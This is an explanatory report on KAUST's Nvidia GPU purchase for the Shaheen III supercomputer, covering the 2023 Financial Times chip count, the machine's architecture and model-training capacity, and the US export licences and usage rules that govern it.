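# KAUST's Nvidia chips and the Shaheen III supercomputer

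## The 2023 report of 3,000 chips and the order behind it

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) is a public graduate research university at Thuwal, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. It has run a supercomputer since it opened in 2009, first Shaheen I, then Shaheen II, and now Shaheen III, which is made by the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Saudi Arabia had bought at least 3,000 of Nvidia's most sought-after AI chips through the university, and other outlets repeated the figure within days. KAUST's and HPE's own documents describe one order, for Shaheen III, which contains 2,800 Nvidia modules. It is hard to establish whether there was ever a second order.

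A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a processor that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but the chips also handle AI training far better than an ordinary computer's central processor (CPU), because training consists largely of the same few arithmetic operations repeated an enormous number of times. Nvidia's leading AI GPU in 2023, the H100, has a theoretical peak of about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, a number format common in AI training. Its predecessor, the A100, has a theoretical peak of about 312 trillion, according to *Otus Supercomputer* (2025), a description of a German research machine that uses H100s.

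Shaheen III uses a related product, the GH200 or Grace Hopper Superchip, a module that joins a GPU of the H100's generation, Hopper, to an Nvidia CPU called Grace. *Training LLMs on HPC Systems* (2025), an account of the OpenGPT-X language-model project, distinguishes the GH200 from an ordinary CPU with an H100 attached because the GH200's two processors are "tightly integrated". The distinction hardly matters for counting chips, since KAUST's user guide, *Shaheen III GPU*, describes each GH200 as a 72-core Grace CPU combined with "an H100 Hopper GPU". Someone at KAUST who referred to the machine's "H100s" would have been using the same term as the guide.

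These chips were scarce in 2023. AGBI, a Gulf business publication, reported that year that Nvidia held 95 percent of the GPU market and that the surge of interest in AI had produced long waiting lists. The US government can also require an export licence for advanced chips, which is permission to send particular goods to a particular buyer, and it can attach conditions. It was already restricting sales to China. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, noted in August 2023 that Chinese companies could get only pared-back versions of Nvidia's best products. A Saudi university was a different sort of customer, but its order still depended on US government decisions.

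### What the Financial Times reported

The Financial Times's August 2023 article *Saudi Arabia and UAE race to buy Nvidia chips* presented the two Gulf states' purchases as part of a worldwide scramble. Its claims about KAUST and the chip supply come from several groups of people, almost all unnamed.

| Claim | Attribution in the article |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia "has bought at least 3,000" H100s through KAUST, at $40,000 each | People familiar with the moves |
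| KAUST "will receive" 3,000 of the chips, worth about $120 million in total, by the end of 2023 | Two people close to the university's AI labs |
| KAUST also owns at least 200 A100s | People close to KAUST |
| Shaheen III will run "700 Grace Hoppers" and start work in 2023 | None given |
| Nvidia will ship about 550,000 H100s worldwide in 2023, mainly to US technology companies | Multiple sources close to Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC |

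KAUST did not immediately respond to the newspaper's questions, and Nvidia declined to comment. The article cites no contract, invoice or shipping record for the 3,000 chips. The $120 million figure is exactly 3,000 times $40,000, so it appears to have been calculated from those numbers rather than taken from a contract.

The article first says that Saudi Arabia "has bought" the chips, and later that KAUST "will receive" them. Both can be true, because a customer can commit to a purchase long before delivery. But only the second statement shows that the chips were not in Thuwal in August 2023.

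The 3,000 chips were only about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's expected shipments of 550,000, but they were a very large purchase for a university. The Financial Times compared them with the 1,024 A100s on which OpenAI was estimated to have trained its GPT-3 model in just over a month, and the 384 A100s on which an Emirati state institute had trained its Falcon model over two months. The article's sources said that KAUST planned to build its own language model with the new chips, and this plan is a large part of why the number attracted notice.

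### The contract with HPE

By then, KAUST had been waiting almost a year for a large consignment of Nvidia hardware. In September 2022, HPE announced that the university had selected it to build Shaheen III, a machine with one part made up of ordinary AMD processors and another of Nvidia modules. The Nvidia part was to have 704 nodes (individual computers within the machine), each with four Grace Hopper Superchips. That makes 2,816 Superchips, which HPE described elsewhere in the announcement as "more than 2,800". HPE expected the whole system to be fully operational in 2023.

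The Next Platform, which covers high-end computing, reported the order as one for 2,800 "Hopper" superchips. The order was announced in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it was not a response to the chatbot boom. HPE listed natural language processing among the intended uses, along with clean combustion, the Red Sea's ecosystems, climate modelling and the Arabian tectonic plate. KAUST was replacing an ageing research computer that more than 20 outside organisations in the kingdom also used. If the chips in the August 2023 article were these chips, KAUST had ordered them before the "race to buy" in the article's headline began.

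KAUST described the order twice in the weeks after the article. On 7 September 2023 Jysoo Lee, who directed the university's research computing facilities, spoke at an industry meeting in Tucson. Lee's slides, *HPC / AI Activities at KAUST & the Middle East* (2023), again listed 704 nodes with four Grace Hopper chips each. The schedule had slipped, and Lee now expected the AMD part in 2023 and the Nvidia part in 2024.

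The second account came in October, when the Financial Times asked about the university's Chinese research ties. In *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips*, Kerr, Al-Atrush and colleagues (2023) reported that KAUST said it had contracted HPE to deliver Shaheen III and that HPE had chosen Nvidia's chips. The university was not buying the chips directly from Nvidia. It had not yet received the order, and staff were worried that it might never arrive. HPE said it was monitoring export controls.

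### One order or two

The Financial Times almost certainly printed a count of nodes as a count of chips when it reported "700 Grace Hoppers", and so understated the Nvidia part of Shaheen III by a factor of four. Every document from HPE and KAUST gives the number of nodes as roughly 700, and each node holds four superchips. The finished machine has seven cabinets of 50 blades, with two nodes per blade, for a total of 700 nodes and 2,800 GH200s. HPE had announced four more nodes, which were evidently dropped.

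With that corrected, the article gives two similar figures, 3,000 H100s and 2,800 modules that each contain an H100-class GPU. These may well be the same order, which some people counted in GPUs and others in nodes. This is an inference that neither KAUST's October statement nor the newspaper's article that month addresses.

Still, several details suggest that the chips and the supercomputer were a single purchase. Kerr and colleagues described people at KAUST who were trying to obtain Nvidia's chips, one of whom feared that Chinese ties were "jeopardising the supercomputer". That wording fits a single purchase. The October article also did not repeat the figure of 3,000 H100s, although it was about KAUST's access to such hardware and appeared in the same newspaper two months later. At least one outlet had already read the August story as describing a single order. TechSpot's *Saudi Arabia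 and UAE invest in thousands of Nvidia chips* said that the university was using the chips to build its supercomputer.

The match is imperfect, though, because 2,800 is 200 short of "at least 3,000". A source could have rounded 2,800 up, but "at least" would be an odd way to describe a rounded-up number. Adding the university's 200 A100s gives exactly 3,000, which may be a coincidence. The dates also conflict. The newspaper's sources expected the H100s by the end of 2023, but about three weeks later Lee told an audience that the Nvidia part of Shaheen III would come in 2024. The most likely explanation is that the sources were using HPE's original timetable, under which everything was to be running in 2023. The article also gave 2023 as the date for Shaheen III itself.

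The article may instead be literally correct, in which case KAUST, or the Saudi state acting through it, would have bought 3,000 H100s in addition to the supercomputer, for a total of about 5,800 Hopper-generation GPUs. KAUST's October statement does not rule this out, because it was about the chips in Shaheen III, and a customer can buy H100s from a server maker or reseller without dealing with Nvidia.

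A second purchase on that scale should have left traces once it arrived. Each H100 of the kind described in *Otus Supercomputer* can draw 700 watts, so 3,000 would need up to 2.1 megawatts before cooling. The whole of Shaheen II drew at most 3.5 megawatts, according to Lee. A university would have little reason to hide a facility of that size from the researchers it was meant to serve.

There is no sign of a separate H100 cluster at KAUST. Lee's talk, given soon after the Financial Times story, did not mention one. It presented Shaheen III as the single system that would take over both the simulation work of Shaheen II and the AI work KAUST had been running on Ibex, a smaller cluster. A second, larger pool of GPUs would have fit poorly with that plan. KAUST has not added the chips to Ibex either. *Compute Nodes*, the university's inventory of that cluster, listed 248 A100s and no H100s in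 June 2026. KAUST had kept the inventory current, since it includes AMD processors that went on sale only in late 2024.

An outside count agrees. The State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, with data to 1 October 2026, charts Hopper-generation GPUs by owner or operator and includes systems with as few as 320 of them. KAUST appears there once, for the 2,800 GH200s in Shaheen III. The index relies on disclosures and published estimates and could miss an unannounced cluster, so the lack of a second KAUST entry is weaker evidence than the university's own inventory.

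The inventory of Ibex also lends some support to the newspaper's sources. Its 248 A100s fit the claim that KAUST owned "at least 200", which suggests that people close to the university knew what hardware it already had. The figure of 3,000 was therefore probably based on a real and very large order rather than gossip. The sources were vaguer about the details of that order, as one would expect with hardware that nobody at KAUST had yet seen.

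So it is very unlikely that 3,000 additional H100s ever went into service at KAUST, but it is harder to show that nobody ordered them. A list of installed hardware would not include an order that the buyer cancelled or that stalled without an American licence. The single-order reading is more likely because it explains more of the evidence with fewer assumptions, but it is unproven.

### From "bought" to "owns"

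Other outlets quickly retold the August article and tended to make its claim more definite. On 16 August, Das (2023), in *Race To AI Supremacy*, wrote for the Indian site Firstpost that KAUST had bought over 3,000 chips "from NVIDIA". The Financial Times had not named a seller, and KAUST's October statement contradicts Das's claim about the seller as far as Shaheen III is concerned. The New Arab's *Saudi Arabia and UAE secure Nvidia GPUs* changed "at least 3,000" to 3,000 and, in its headline, described the chips as secured rather than bought. Fast Company Middle East's *Saudi Arabia and UAE snap up Nvidia chips* described Shaheen III as powered by 700 H100s, which combines the original article's two figures into one that matches neither.

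Some articles described the chips both as acquired and as still to come. MEED's 2023 article is headlined *Saudi Arabia and UAE acquire Nvidia chips*, but the line beneath reads that KAUST "is expected to receive" them. Data Center Dynamics wrote that the Saudi government "has acquired" at least 3,000 H100s and then, correctly, that they had yet to be delivered. It used "owns" only for the A100s. The German broadcaster DW was more careful than most, writing in *US-China 'tech war'* that the university "is supposed to get" 3,000 H100s by the end of the year.

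By the autumn of 2023, KAUST neither owned nor had received any of the chips in the HPE order, though a reader who saw only the words "acquired" and "secured" could reasonably have concluded that it owned 3,000 H100s. According to KAUST (2025), ownership of Shaheen III's GPUs passed from HPE to KAUST in October 2025, under a US export licence. That was more than two years after the newspaper reported that KAUST had bought these chips or very similar ones.

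## How Shaheen III is built and how large a model it can train

Shaheen III has two partitions. One consists of the GPUs that KAUST took over from HPE in October 2025. The other uses AMD processors, and researchers had been using it since February 2024, about two years before the GPU partition opened. The partitions share a network and use the same type of job scheduler, but they suit different programs. According to KAUST's user guide, code written for the AMD processors is unlikely to benefit from the GPUs unless it has been rewritten for them.

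The figures below come from that guide, KAUST's training slides for users (*Shaheen III HPC 101*, 2025), and the GPU partition's entry in TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers.

| | CPU partition | GPU partition |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinets | 18 | 7 |
| Nodes | 4,608 | 700 |
| Processors per node | Two 96-core AMD chips | Four GH200s |
| Total | 884,736 cores | 2,800 GH200s |
| Memory per node | 384 GB | 860 GB usable |
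| Network links per node | One, at 200 Gb/s | Four, at 200 Gb/s each |
| Speed on HPL | 35.66 petaflop/s | 122.8 petaflop/s |
| Speed on HPCG | 0.65 petaflop/s | 1.21 petaflop/s |
| Power | 5.3 MW | 1.98 MW |
| TOP500 rank on entry | 20th (November 2023) | 18th (November 2025) |

The GPU partition is more than three times as fast as the CPU partition on HPL, the standard linear-algebra test, and draws well under half the power. It is less than twice as fast on HPCG, which HPE (2025) describes as a measure of performance on scientific applications. HPCG spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory, and faster arithmetic does little to shorten that time.

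### Rankings and what they measure

The HPL benchmark times a computer as it solves a large system of linear equations. For Shaheen III's GPU partition, the system had about 8 million unknowns. Solving n equations this way takes about (2/3)n³ operations, so at 122.8 petaflop/s the run lasted roughly 46 minutes. The result ranked 18th in November 2025 and 22nd in June 2026.

The GPU partition is probably 24th on the November 2026 list. TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the top ten, but two new machines entered the list just below it. Hangang, a South Korean system, is 12th. It reached 342.6 petaflop/s with the same HPE platform and Nvidia superchips as Shaheen III, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). Lux, an American machine described in Roach's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026), is 14th.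 ServerNews also counted 27 systems at or above 100 petaflop/s, up from 25 in June, and the two new machines would account for the whole increase. Shaheen III could still have dropped another place if a machine ranked just below it was upgraded.

KAUST calls the GPU partition the fastest supercomputer in the Middle East at the time of its installation. KAUST (2023) had made the same claim about the CPU partition, but Middle East AI News' *Core42's HPC systems ranked 1 & 2 in the Middle East* later placed Shaheen III fourth in the region, behind two systems from the Emirati company Core42 and one in Israel. These rankings come from a list that includes only machines whose owners submit a result, and a company with a large AI cluster doesn't have to submit one. The Next Platform cautions that the list "by no means encapsulates the entire HPC market".

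A more basic problem with judging an AI machine by its rank is that HPL requires 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Climate models and engineering simulations often need that precision because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Training a language model needs much less precision because each step is only a rough correction estimated from a small sample of the data. Developers therefore do most of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers, which carry about three digits, and sometimes in 8-bit ones.

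Shorter numbers let a chip do more operations at once. The H100's 64-bit peak is 67 trillion operations per second, and its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion is nearly 15 times as high. Its 8-bit peak is roughly double the 16-bit one. The ratio of low-precision to 64-bit speed varies between kinds of chip, so two machines with the same HPL score can differ greatly in how fast they train models.

A related test, HPL-MxP, allows mixed number formats and is closer to AI work. The American supercomputer El Capitan scores 1.809 exaflop/s (1,809 petaflop/s) on HPL and 16.7 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026).

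### From chips to training time

Shaheen III's 2,800 GPUs have a combined theoretical peak of about 2.8 × 10^18 16-bit operations per second. Real training runs fall well short of this peak because the chips spend part of their time exchanging data. A reasonable target for a well-tuned run is 40 percent of the peak, which would give about 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second, or 9.6 × 10^22 a day.

The cost of training a language model is roughly

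FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the word fragments in its training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text, roughly the figures for Meta's Llama 3 70B from 2024, therefore takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Shaheen III would need about 66 days if it did nothing else. The table uses the same method for some other models, and its last column assumes the 64 GPUs that KAUST allows one user by default.

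| Training run | FLOP | All 2,800 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^22 | 21 hours | 38 days |
| GPT-3 (2020): 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3.3 days | 144 days |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 66 days | 7.9 years |
| Grok 4 (2025), by an outside estimate | 5 × 10^26 | 14 years | More than 600 years |

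The 40 percent figure is an assumption and may be too high. Meta reported that training Llama 3 70B took 6.4 million H100 hours, which implies that the chips averaged about 28 percent of their peak. At that rate, the same job would take Shaheen III 95 days. KAUST's network could also slow training, because each GPU has a 200 Gb/s link, half of what Nvidia provides in its own DGX H100 servers.

The GPUs' power setting could also slow training. KAUST's slides list a 64-bit peak of 54.5 trillion operations per second for each GPU at 600 watts, about a fifth below Nvidia's rating for an H100 at its full 700 watts. If 16-bit speed falls in proportion, the 66 days become 81. The real loss may be smaller, since a chip that is waiting for data does not need its full power allowance. Training partly in 8-bit numbers could also recover some of the time. Allowing for all this, two to four months is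 a fair estimate for a model of this size.

KAUST has enough memory to train a much larger model. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter itself, the latest correction to it and a running record of past corrections. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 1.1 terabytes, plus working space, and the GPUs have 266 terabytes of fast memory in total. Computing time is a much tighter limit. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind recommended training on about 20 tokens per parameter to get the best model from a fixed amount of computing. At that ratio, 90 days on the whole partition would be enough to train a model of about 270 billion parameters. Many developers now prefer to train a smaller model on far more text, as Meta did, because the smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards.

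This is a lot of computing for a university, but far less than frontier models use. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 80 times as much as the 70-billion-parameter model would take. The leading models of late 2026 have probably taken more. Shaheen III could still train a model that crosses the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The full partition would reach that amount in about three and a half months.

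### Sharing the machine

All these whole-machine figures assume that everyone else stops using the machine. A 66-day run would use 18 percent of the partition's annual capacity. The same run on a quarter of the GPUs would disrupt other users less but take almost nine months.

Shaheen III has many other users who could be disrupted. KAUST's slides list more than 60 of its professors who lead projects on the machine, as well as outside users that include 19 other Saudi universities and 10 Saudi companies and agencies. Their work ranges from climate modelling and chemistry to engineering simulation and the analysis of 20,000 rice genomes. Much of it has run on the CPU partition and may stay there because rewriting code takes effort, so competition for the GPUs is probably milder than the list of users suggests. But AI researchers still share the GPUs with other users, and the software KAUST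 provides on them includes GROMACS, a standard package for simulating molecules.

KAUST limits how many GPUs each user can have and for how long. It allocates only whole nodes, and one user can have up to 64 GPUs, or 16 nodes, so 43 users at the limit would nearly fill the partition. Anyone who wants more must justify the request and show that the program would make good use of the extra GPUs. KAUST can therefore lift the limit, and if it decided to build a large language model, it could give the project hundreds of GPUs, leaving fewer for other users.

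Without such an exception, the 70-billion-parameter model would take nearly eight years, by which time it would be out of date. The 7-billion-parameter model is feasible at 38 days, or about 47 if the power setting reduces the speed by a fifth. Training it would still be tedious, because KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU Partition* (2026), a short reference guide, gives a maximum of 24 hours for each job in the default queue. A 38-day run would need at least 39 jobs in succession, each of which would save the state of the model for the next one to load. Developers of large models save their progress regularly anyway, but here each new job might also have to wait in the queue.

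The default limit prevents a research group from training a large model from scratch, but it is much less of an obstacle to adapting an existing one. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a further billion tokens, for instance to improve its performance in a language or technical subject, takes about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. This takes less than five hours on 64 GPUs, and the model fits easily into their combined 6 terabytes of fast memory.

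### KAUST's other GPUs

KAUST's researchers can also use two smaller pools of GPUs. One is the Ibex cluster, which has 248 A100s. Their combined 16-bit peak equals that of about 78 H100s, which is less than 3 percent of the peak of Shaheen III's GPU partition.

The other pool is a cloud service called Orix. KAUST's *Cloud Request on Orix*, an application form dated June 2026, describes it as a cluster of 64 H100s and 64 H200s offered "for a limited period", which suggests that KAUST rents it. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so the cluster has about twice the computing power of one user's default share of Shaheen III. Applicants must explain why KAUST's on-site equipment is inadequate for their project.

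Orix is open only to KAUST's staff, students and postdoctoral researchers, and they may not use it for work with outside collaborators, even informal ones. Research groups can reserve GPUs in advance. Users can also run jobs on idle GPUs, but the system may interrupt those jobs at any time, so idle GPUs are a poor choice for a long training run. Orix is unlikely to be part of the 3,000 H100s in the Financial Times's 2023 report, since it has only 64 H100s and KAUST is offering them only temporarily.

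## The US export licence and the conditions on using the machine

When KAUST ordered Shaheen III in 2022, the newest US restrictions on AI chips targeted China and Russia. By the time the university took ownership of the GPUs in October 2025, chips of this class needed a US licence to enter Saudi Arabia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export licences within the US Commerce Department, wrote the rules that added this requirement.

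KAUST was already subject to American conditions before the US introduced its rules for AI chips. The university has had terms of use for its supercomputers since October 2009, and the revision history in the March 2024 version (KAUST, 2024) includes a 2021 update to a US list of country tiers. BIS kept rewriting the AI chip rules while KAUST waited for its order.

### A licence requirement for Saudi Arabia

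On 28 August 2023, Nvidia disclosed in a regulatory filing that the US government had told it of "an additional licensing requirement for a subset of A100 and H100 products". The requirement covered certain customers and regions, including some Middle Eastern countries, according to Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia's sales of AI chips to some countries*. Arab News' *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia to some Middle East countries* dates the government's notice to Nvidia's second fiscal quarter, which ended on 30 July. So some buyers in the region already needed a licence when the Financial Times reported KAUST's purchase in August.

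It is unclear whether KAUST was one of them. Nvidia did not name the countries and mentioned only some A100 and H100 products, which may not have included the GH200. John Calabrese, who teaches US foreign policy at American University in Washington, told DW that Saudi Arabia was probably under close scrutiny, along with Iran and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but called this a best guess. A BIS spokesperson told Fox Business that the administration "has not blocked chip sales to the Middle East" and that a federal law restricts what the bureau can publish about specific licences. That law is one reason most of the public information about KAUST's licence comes from KAUST.

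The uncertainty about Saudi Arabia ended in October 2023, 13 months after HPE announced the KAUST contract. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with effect from 17 November. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, which covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology. D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

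The BIS rule set a presumption of approval for countries outside D:5 and Macau, including Saudi Arabia, which means that officials expect to grant a licence unless they find a reason not to. The presumption did not cover a buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in Macau or a D:5 country. KAUST is a Saudi institution, so its Chinese students and research partners did not remove the presumption, although officials could still consider them when reviewing an application or setting conditions. The rule's separate section on chips for supercomputers applied only to Macau and D:5.

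### The order in TPP

BIS uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP, to decide which chips need a licence:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

An H100-class GPU has a TPP of about 15,800 at 16-bit precision (989 × 16). The 8-bit result is practically the same, because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more need a licence, so each of Shaheen III's GPUs is at more than three times the threshold. The older A100 only just exceeds it, at 4,992 (312 × 16).

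The 2023 rule applied to each chip, no matter how few a customer bought. Later rules also limited total quantities, and the table compares those limits with KAUST's order.

| | TPP | Equivalent in H100-class GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Licence threshold for a single chip | 4,800 | 0.3 |
| November 2026 threshold for remote use by companies based in Macau or D:5 countries | 12 million | 758 |
| Yearly exemption for small orders in the January 2025 rule | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
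| Shaheen III's GPU partition | 44.3 million | 2,800 |

### The wait for the GPUs

The US was slow to grant licences in 2024, despite the presumption of approval. Shilov's *U.S. delays Nvidia, AMD AI GPU export licenses to Middle East* relays a Bloomberg report that the US government had delayed or left unanswered applications from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Cerebras during a national security review. Officials worried that buyers might resell the chips to China, or that Chinese companies might use them remotely through data centres in the Gulf. They were also planning how to secure and manage such facilities. The report does not mention KAUST or HPE, but it describes the review that an application for a large Saudi machine faced that year.

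In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published a broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Saudi Arabia was in the middle tier, where licence applications had a presumption of approval, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

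The rule also exempted small orders. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), a buyer outside Macau and the D:5 countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips in a calendar year without a licence. KAUST's order was about 65 percent over that limit. Splitting the delivery between two years would have kept each year's shipment under the limit, but the exemption did not authorise transfers within a country, which could have been a problem because HPE installed the machine before handing it over.

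The exemption soon mattered less. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The department called this a rescission, but the rule stayed legally in effect, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The announcement brought Saudi buyers little immediate relief. Earlier rules still required government approval for every sale of these chips to the kingdom, and approvals remained slow, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

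KAUST formally accepted the GPUs at the October 2025 handover, a month before the Commerce Department approved a larger shipment for the Saudi company Humain. KAUST said in *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East's most powerful supercomputer* (2025) that the transfer complied fully with the conditions of its BIS export licence, but did not say when BIS had granted the licence or when the GPUs had reached Thuwal. Acceptance normally follows tests on the installed machine, so the GPUs had probably been there for some time. Ownership of a supercomputer often passes to the customer at acceptance, so HPE's ownership until October is not in itself a sign of trouble with the licence.

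The opening of the GPU partition slipped from 2023 to 2024 and then to early 2026. Neither KAUST's announcement nor the reporting on slow licences links this delay to the licence. The licence cannot easily explain all of it, because Lee had already given the 2024 date in September 2023, several weeks before BIS published its new rule. The CPU partition was also late, but only by a couple of months.

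A shortage of GH200s does not fully explain the delay either. HPE used the same modules in Alps, a much larger Swiss supercomputer that entered the TOP500 ranking in June 2024, so it could evidently obtain and install them in large numbers well over a year before KAUST took ownership of its own. The 2023 rule did not require a licence for Switzerland. Licensing is therefore a plausible cause of the later part of the delay, but a problem with the site, the contract or the acceptance tests could also explain it.

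### KAUST's Chinese ties

Kerr and colleagues reported in October 2023 that the KAUST staff who feared that Chinese ties endangered the supercomputer had raised their concerns with the university's leadership. Chinese academics made up 20 percent of the university's students, 34 percent of its postdoctoral researchers and 9 percent of its faculty. KAUST called its exchange with China "thriving". Tony Chan, then its president, had signed agreements with universities in Shenzhen to share research capabilities and exchange talent. In September 2023 Chan co-wrote an essay for Foreign Policy arguing that America could not stop China's rise and should not try.

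The staff were guessing how Washington would react, and the article quotes no US official who had threatened the order, but their guess was reasonable. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told DW that the US was mainly concerned that Chinese firms might use Middle Eastern countries to get around the restrictions. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, thought officials worried more about espionage, reverse-engineering and unintentional transfer than about deliberate deliveries by Gulf governments.

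Smuggling 2,800 modules out of a liquid-cooled supercomputer would be difficult and hard to conceal. Misusing a login is much easier, since someone in Shenzhen with a valid account could run jobs in Thuwal. KAUST's reply to the Financial Times dealt mainly with this kind of access. The university said that nobody could use its computers without "strict, internationally compliant controls", and that it had a monitoring framework for Shaheen III. Only its own system administrators and HPE's teams had physical access to the machine or access to its system software.

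Edward Byrne, who succeeded Chan in 2024, took a clearer public position. He signalled that KAUST would put US technology first and would cut ties with China if they jeopardised its access to American chips, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*. The head of Alat, a Saudi state-backed investment company, had made a similar commitment in May 2024. Byrne's conditional commitment is not evidence that KAUST ended any collaboration.

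### Who may use Shaheen III

The March 2024 terms covered all of the laboratory's systems, including Shaheen III and Ibex, and limited their use to education and research in listed fields such as desalination, clean combustion and Red Sea ecology. AI was not on the list. In October, KAUST replaced these terms with its *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024), which add data science and several other fields for Shaheen III and let Ibex users do any research that university policy and the export rules allow. The new terms apply only to Ibex and Shaheen III's CPU partition. KAUST issued them a year before it took over the GPUs.

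Both versions require KAUST to check users and their organisations against the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several American agencies' lists of restricted parties. The October procedures allow one exception, for organisations that appear only on the Unverified List, which covers parties whose credentials BIS has been unable to confirm. A KAUST committee may admit these organisations after the university's lawyers approve.

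The October procedures also prohibit military, national security and intelligence work, work on certain missiles and drones, and the design or production of conventional, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Outside organisations must sign an application before their staff can open accounts, and the head of each project on the CPU partition must report on all activity there at least every three months. These reports can help KAUST notice when a project drifts from its stated purpose, although a careful user could presumably describe forbidden work as harmless.

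KAUST admits organisations and nationals from Computer Tiers 1 and 3 to the CPU partition. These tiers come from an older US scheme for computer exports and are unrelated to those of the AI Diffusion Rule. Tier 3 includes China and Russia, but also India, Israel and Saudi Arabia itself, so KAUST could hardly exclude the whole tier. Only Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria are outside both lists. A Chinese national who passes the screening can therefore use the CPU partition, unless an export licence or another regulation forbids it.

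Access to the GPU partition is more tightly controlled. According to KAUST's user guide, a researcher off campus must first join the university's private network. Everyone then opens a virtual desktop in a web browser, confirms the login with a second device or code, and connects to the GPUs from there. A virtual desktop runs on the operator's equipment and sends the user little more than a picture of the screen. The operator can use it to restrict file copying and record what users do.

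KAUST also restricts access to the GPUs while a user is travelling in a D:5 country, a group that includes China, Russia, Iraq and Lebanon. The restriction depends on the user's location rather than citizenship, so a Chinese student working in Thuwal would not be subject to it.

This is not enough to establish whether Chinese nationals can use the GPUs. The travel restriction in the guide is one example from a separate GPU access policy, which may contain other limits, and the October 2024 procedures do not cover the GPU partition. BIS can also write conditions about users into a licence, and KAUST's terms refer to outside organisations that the US government has specifically approved in a licence. A ban by nationality is possible, but neither the guide nor the procedures contain one.

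KAUST also checks purchases of new chips through its *GPU/Export-Controlled Component Procurement Procedure*, which applies to any researcher, student or member of staff who wants a high-performance GPU, even a single one for a desktop workstation. The request goes to the export compliance and procurement teams before anyone can place an order, so a laboratory could hardly buy hundreds of H100s without the central administration finding out.

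### The rules of 2026

In July 2026 the US government greatly relaxed its export rules for the UAE, moving it from country group D:4 to A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, explain that approved recipients can now receive advanced chips without a licence. These are Emirati government agencies, several American AI companies, and the Emirati firms G42 and Core42. G42 and Core42 will lose this privilege unless they become US companies by 10 April 2027.

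Saudi Arabia does not appear to have received anything comparable. Just Security expected the kingdom to ask for a similar arrangement and doubted that a rule favouring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel would last. But in November 2026 BIS confirmed the licence requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If KAUST ordered a successor to Shaheen III today, HPE would still need a licence to deliver it.

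The November regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after the Commerce Department stopped enforcing it. Its main purpose was to stop companies based in Macau or a D:5 country from renting abroad the computing power they cannot import. An exporter now needs a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide such companies with more than 12 million TPP. The requirement also covers a data centre that starts providing that much after the chips have arrived, so it can apply to machines already in operation. Centres that were providing that much before 19 November have 90 days to obtain a licence.

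KAUST is unlikely to reach that threshold by accident. It would have to let companies based in Macau or D:5 countries use more than 758 GPUs, which is over a quarter of the partition and about twelve times the default limit for one user. The rule depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so the many Chinese students and postdoctoral researchers at KAUST do not count towards the total merely because of their nationality. The conditions in KAUST's own licence probably restrict the university more than this rule.

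## What the chips meant for Saudi AI models

In August 2023 the Financial Times, citing multiple sources close to the university, reported that KAUST would use its new Nvidia chips to build a language model similar to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. The sources said the project was in KAUST's Provable Responsible AI and Data Analytics lab, where most of the researchers were Chinese. Two KAUST sources said that many Chinese AI specialists had come to the university because they had graduated from Chinese universities on an American trade blacklist and so could not study or work in the US.

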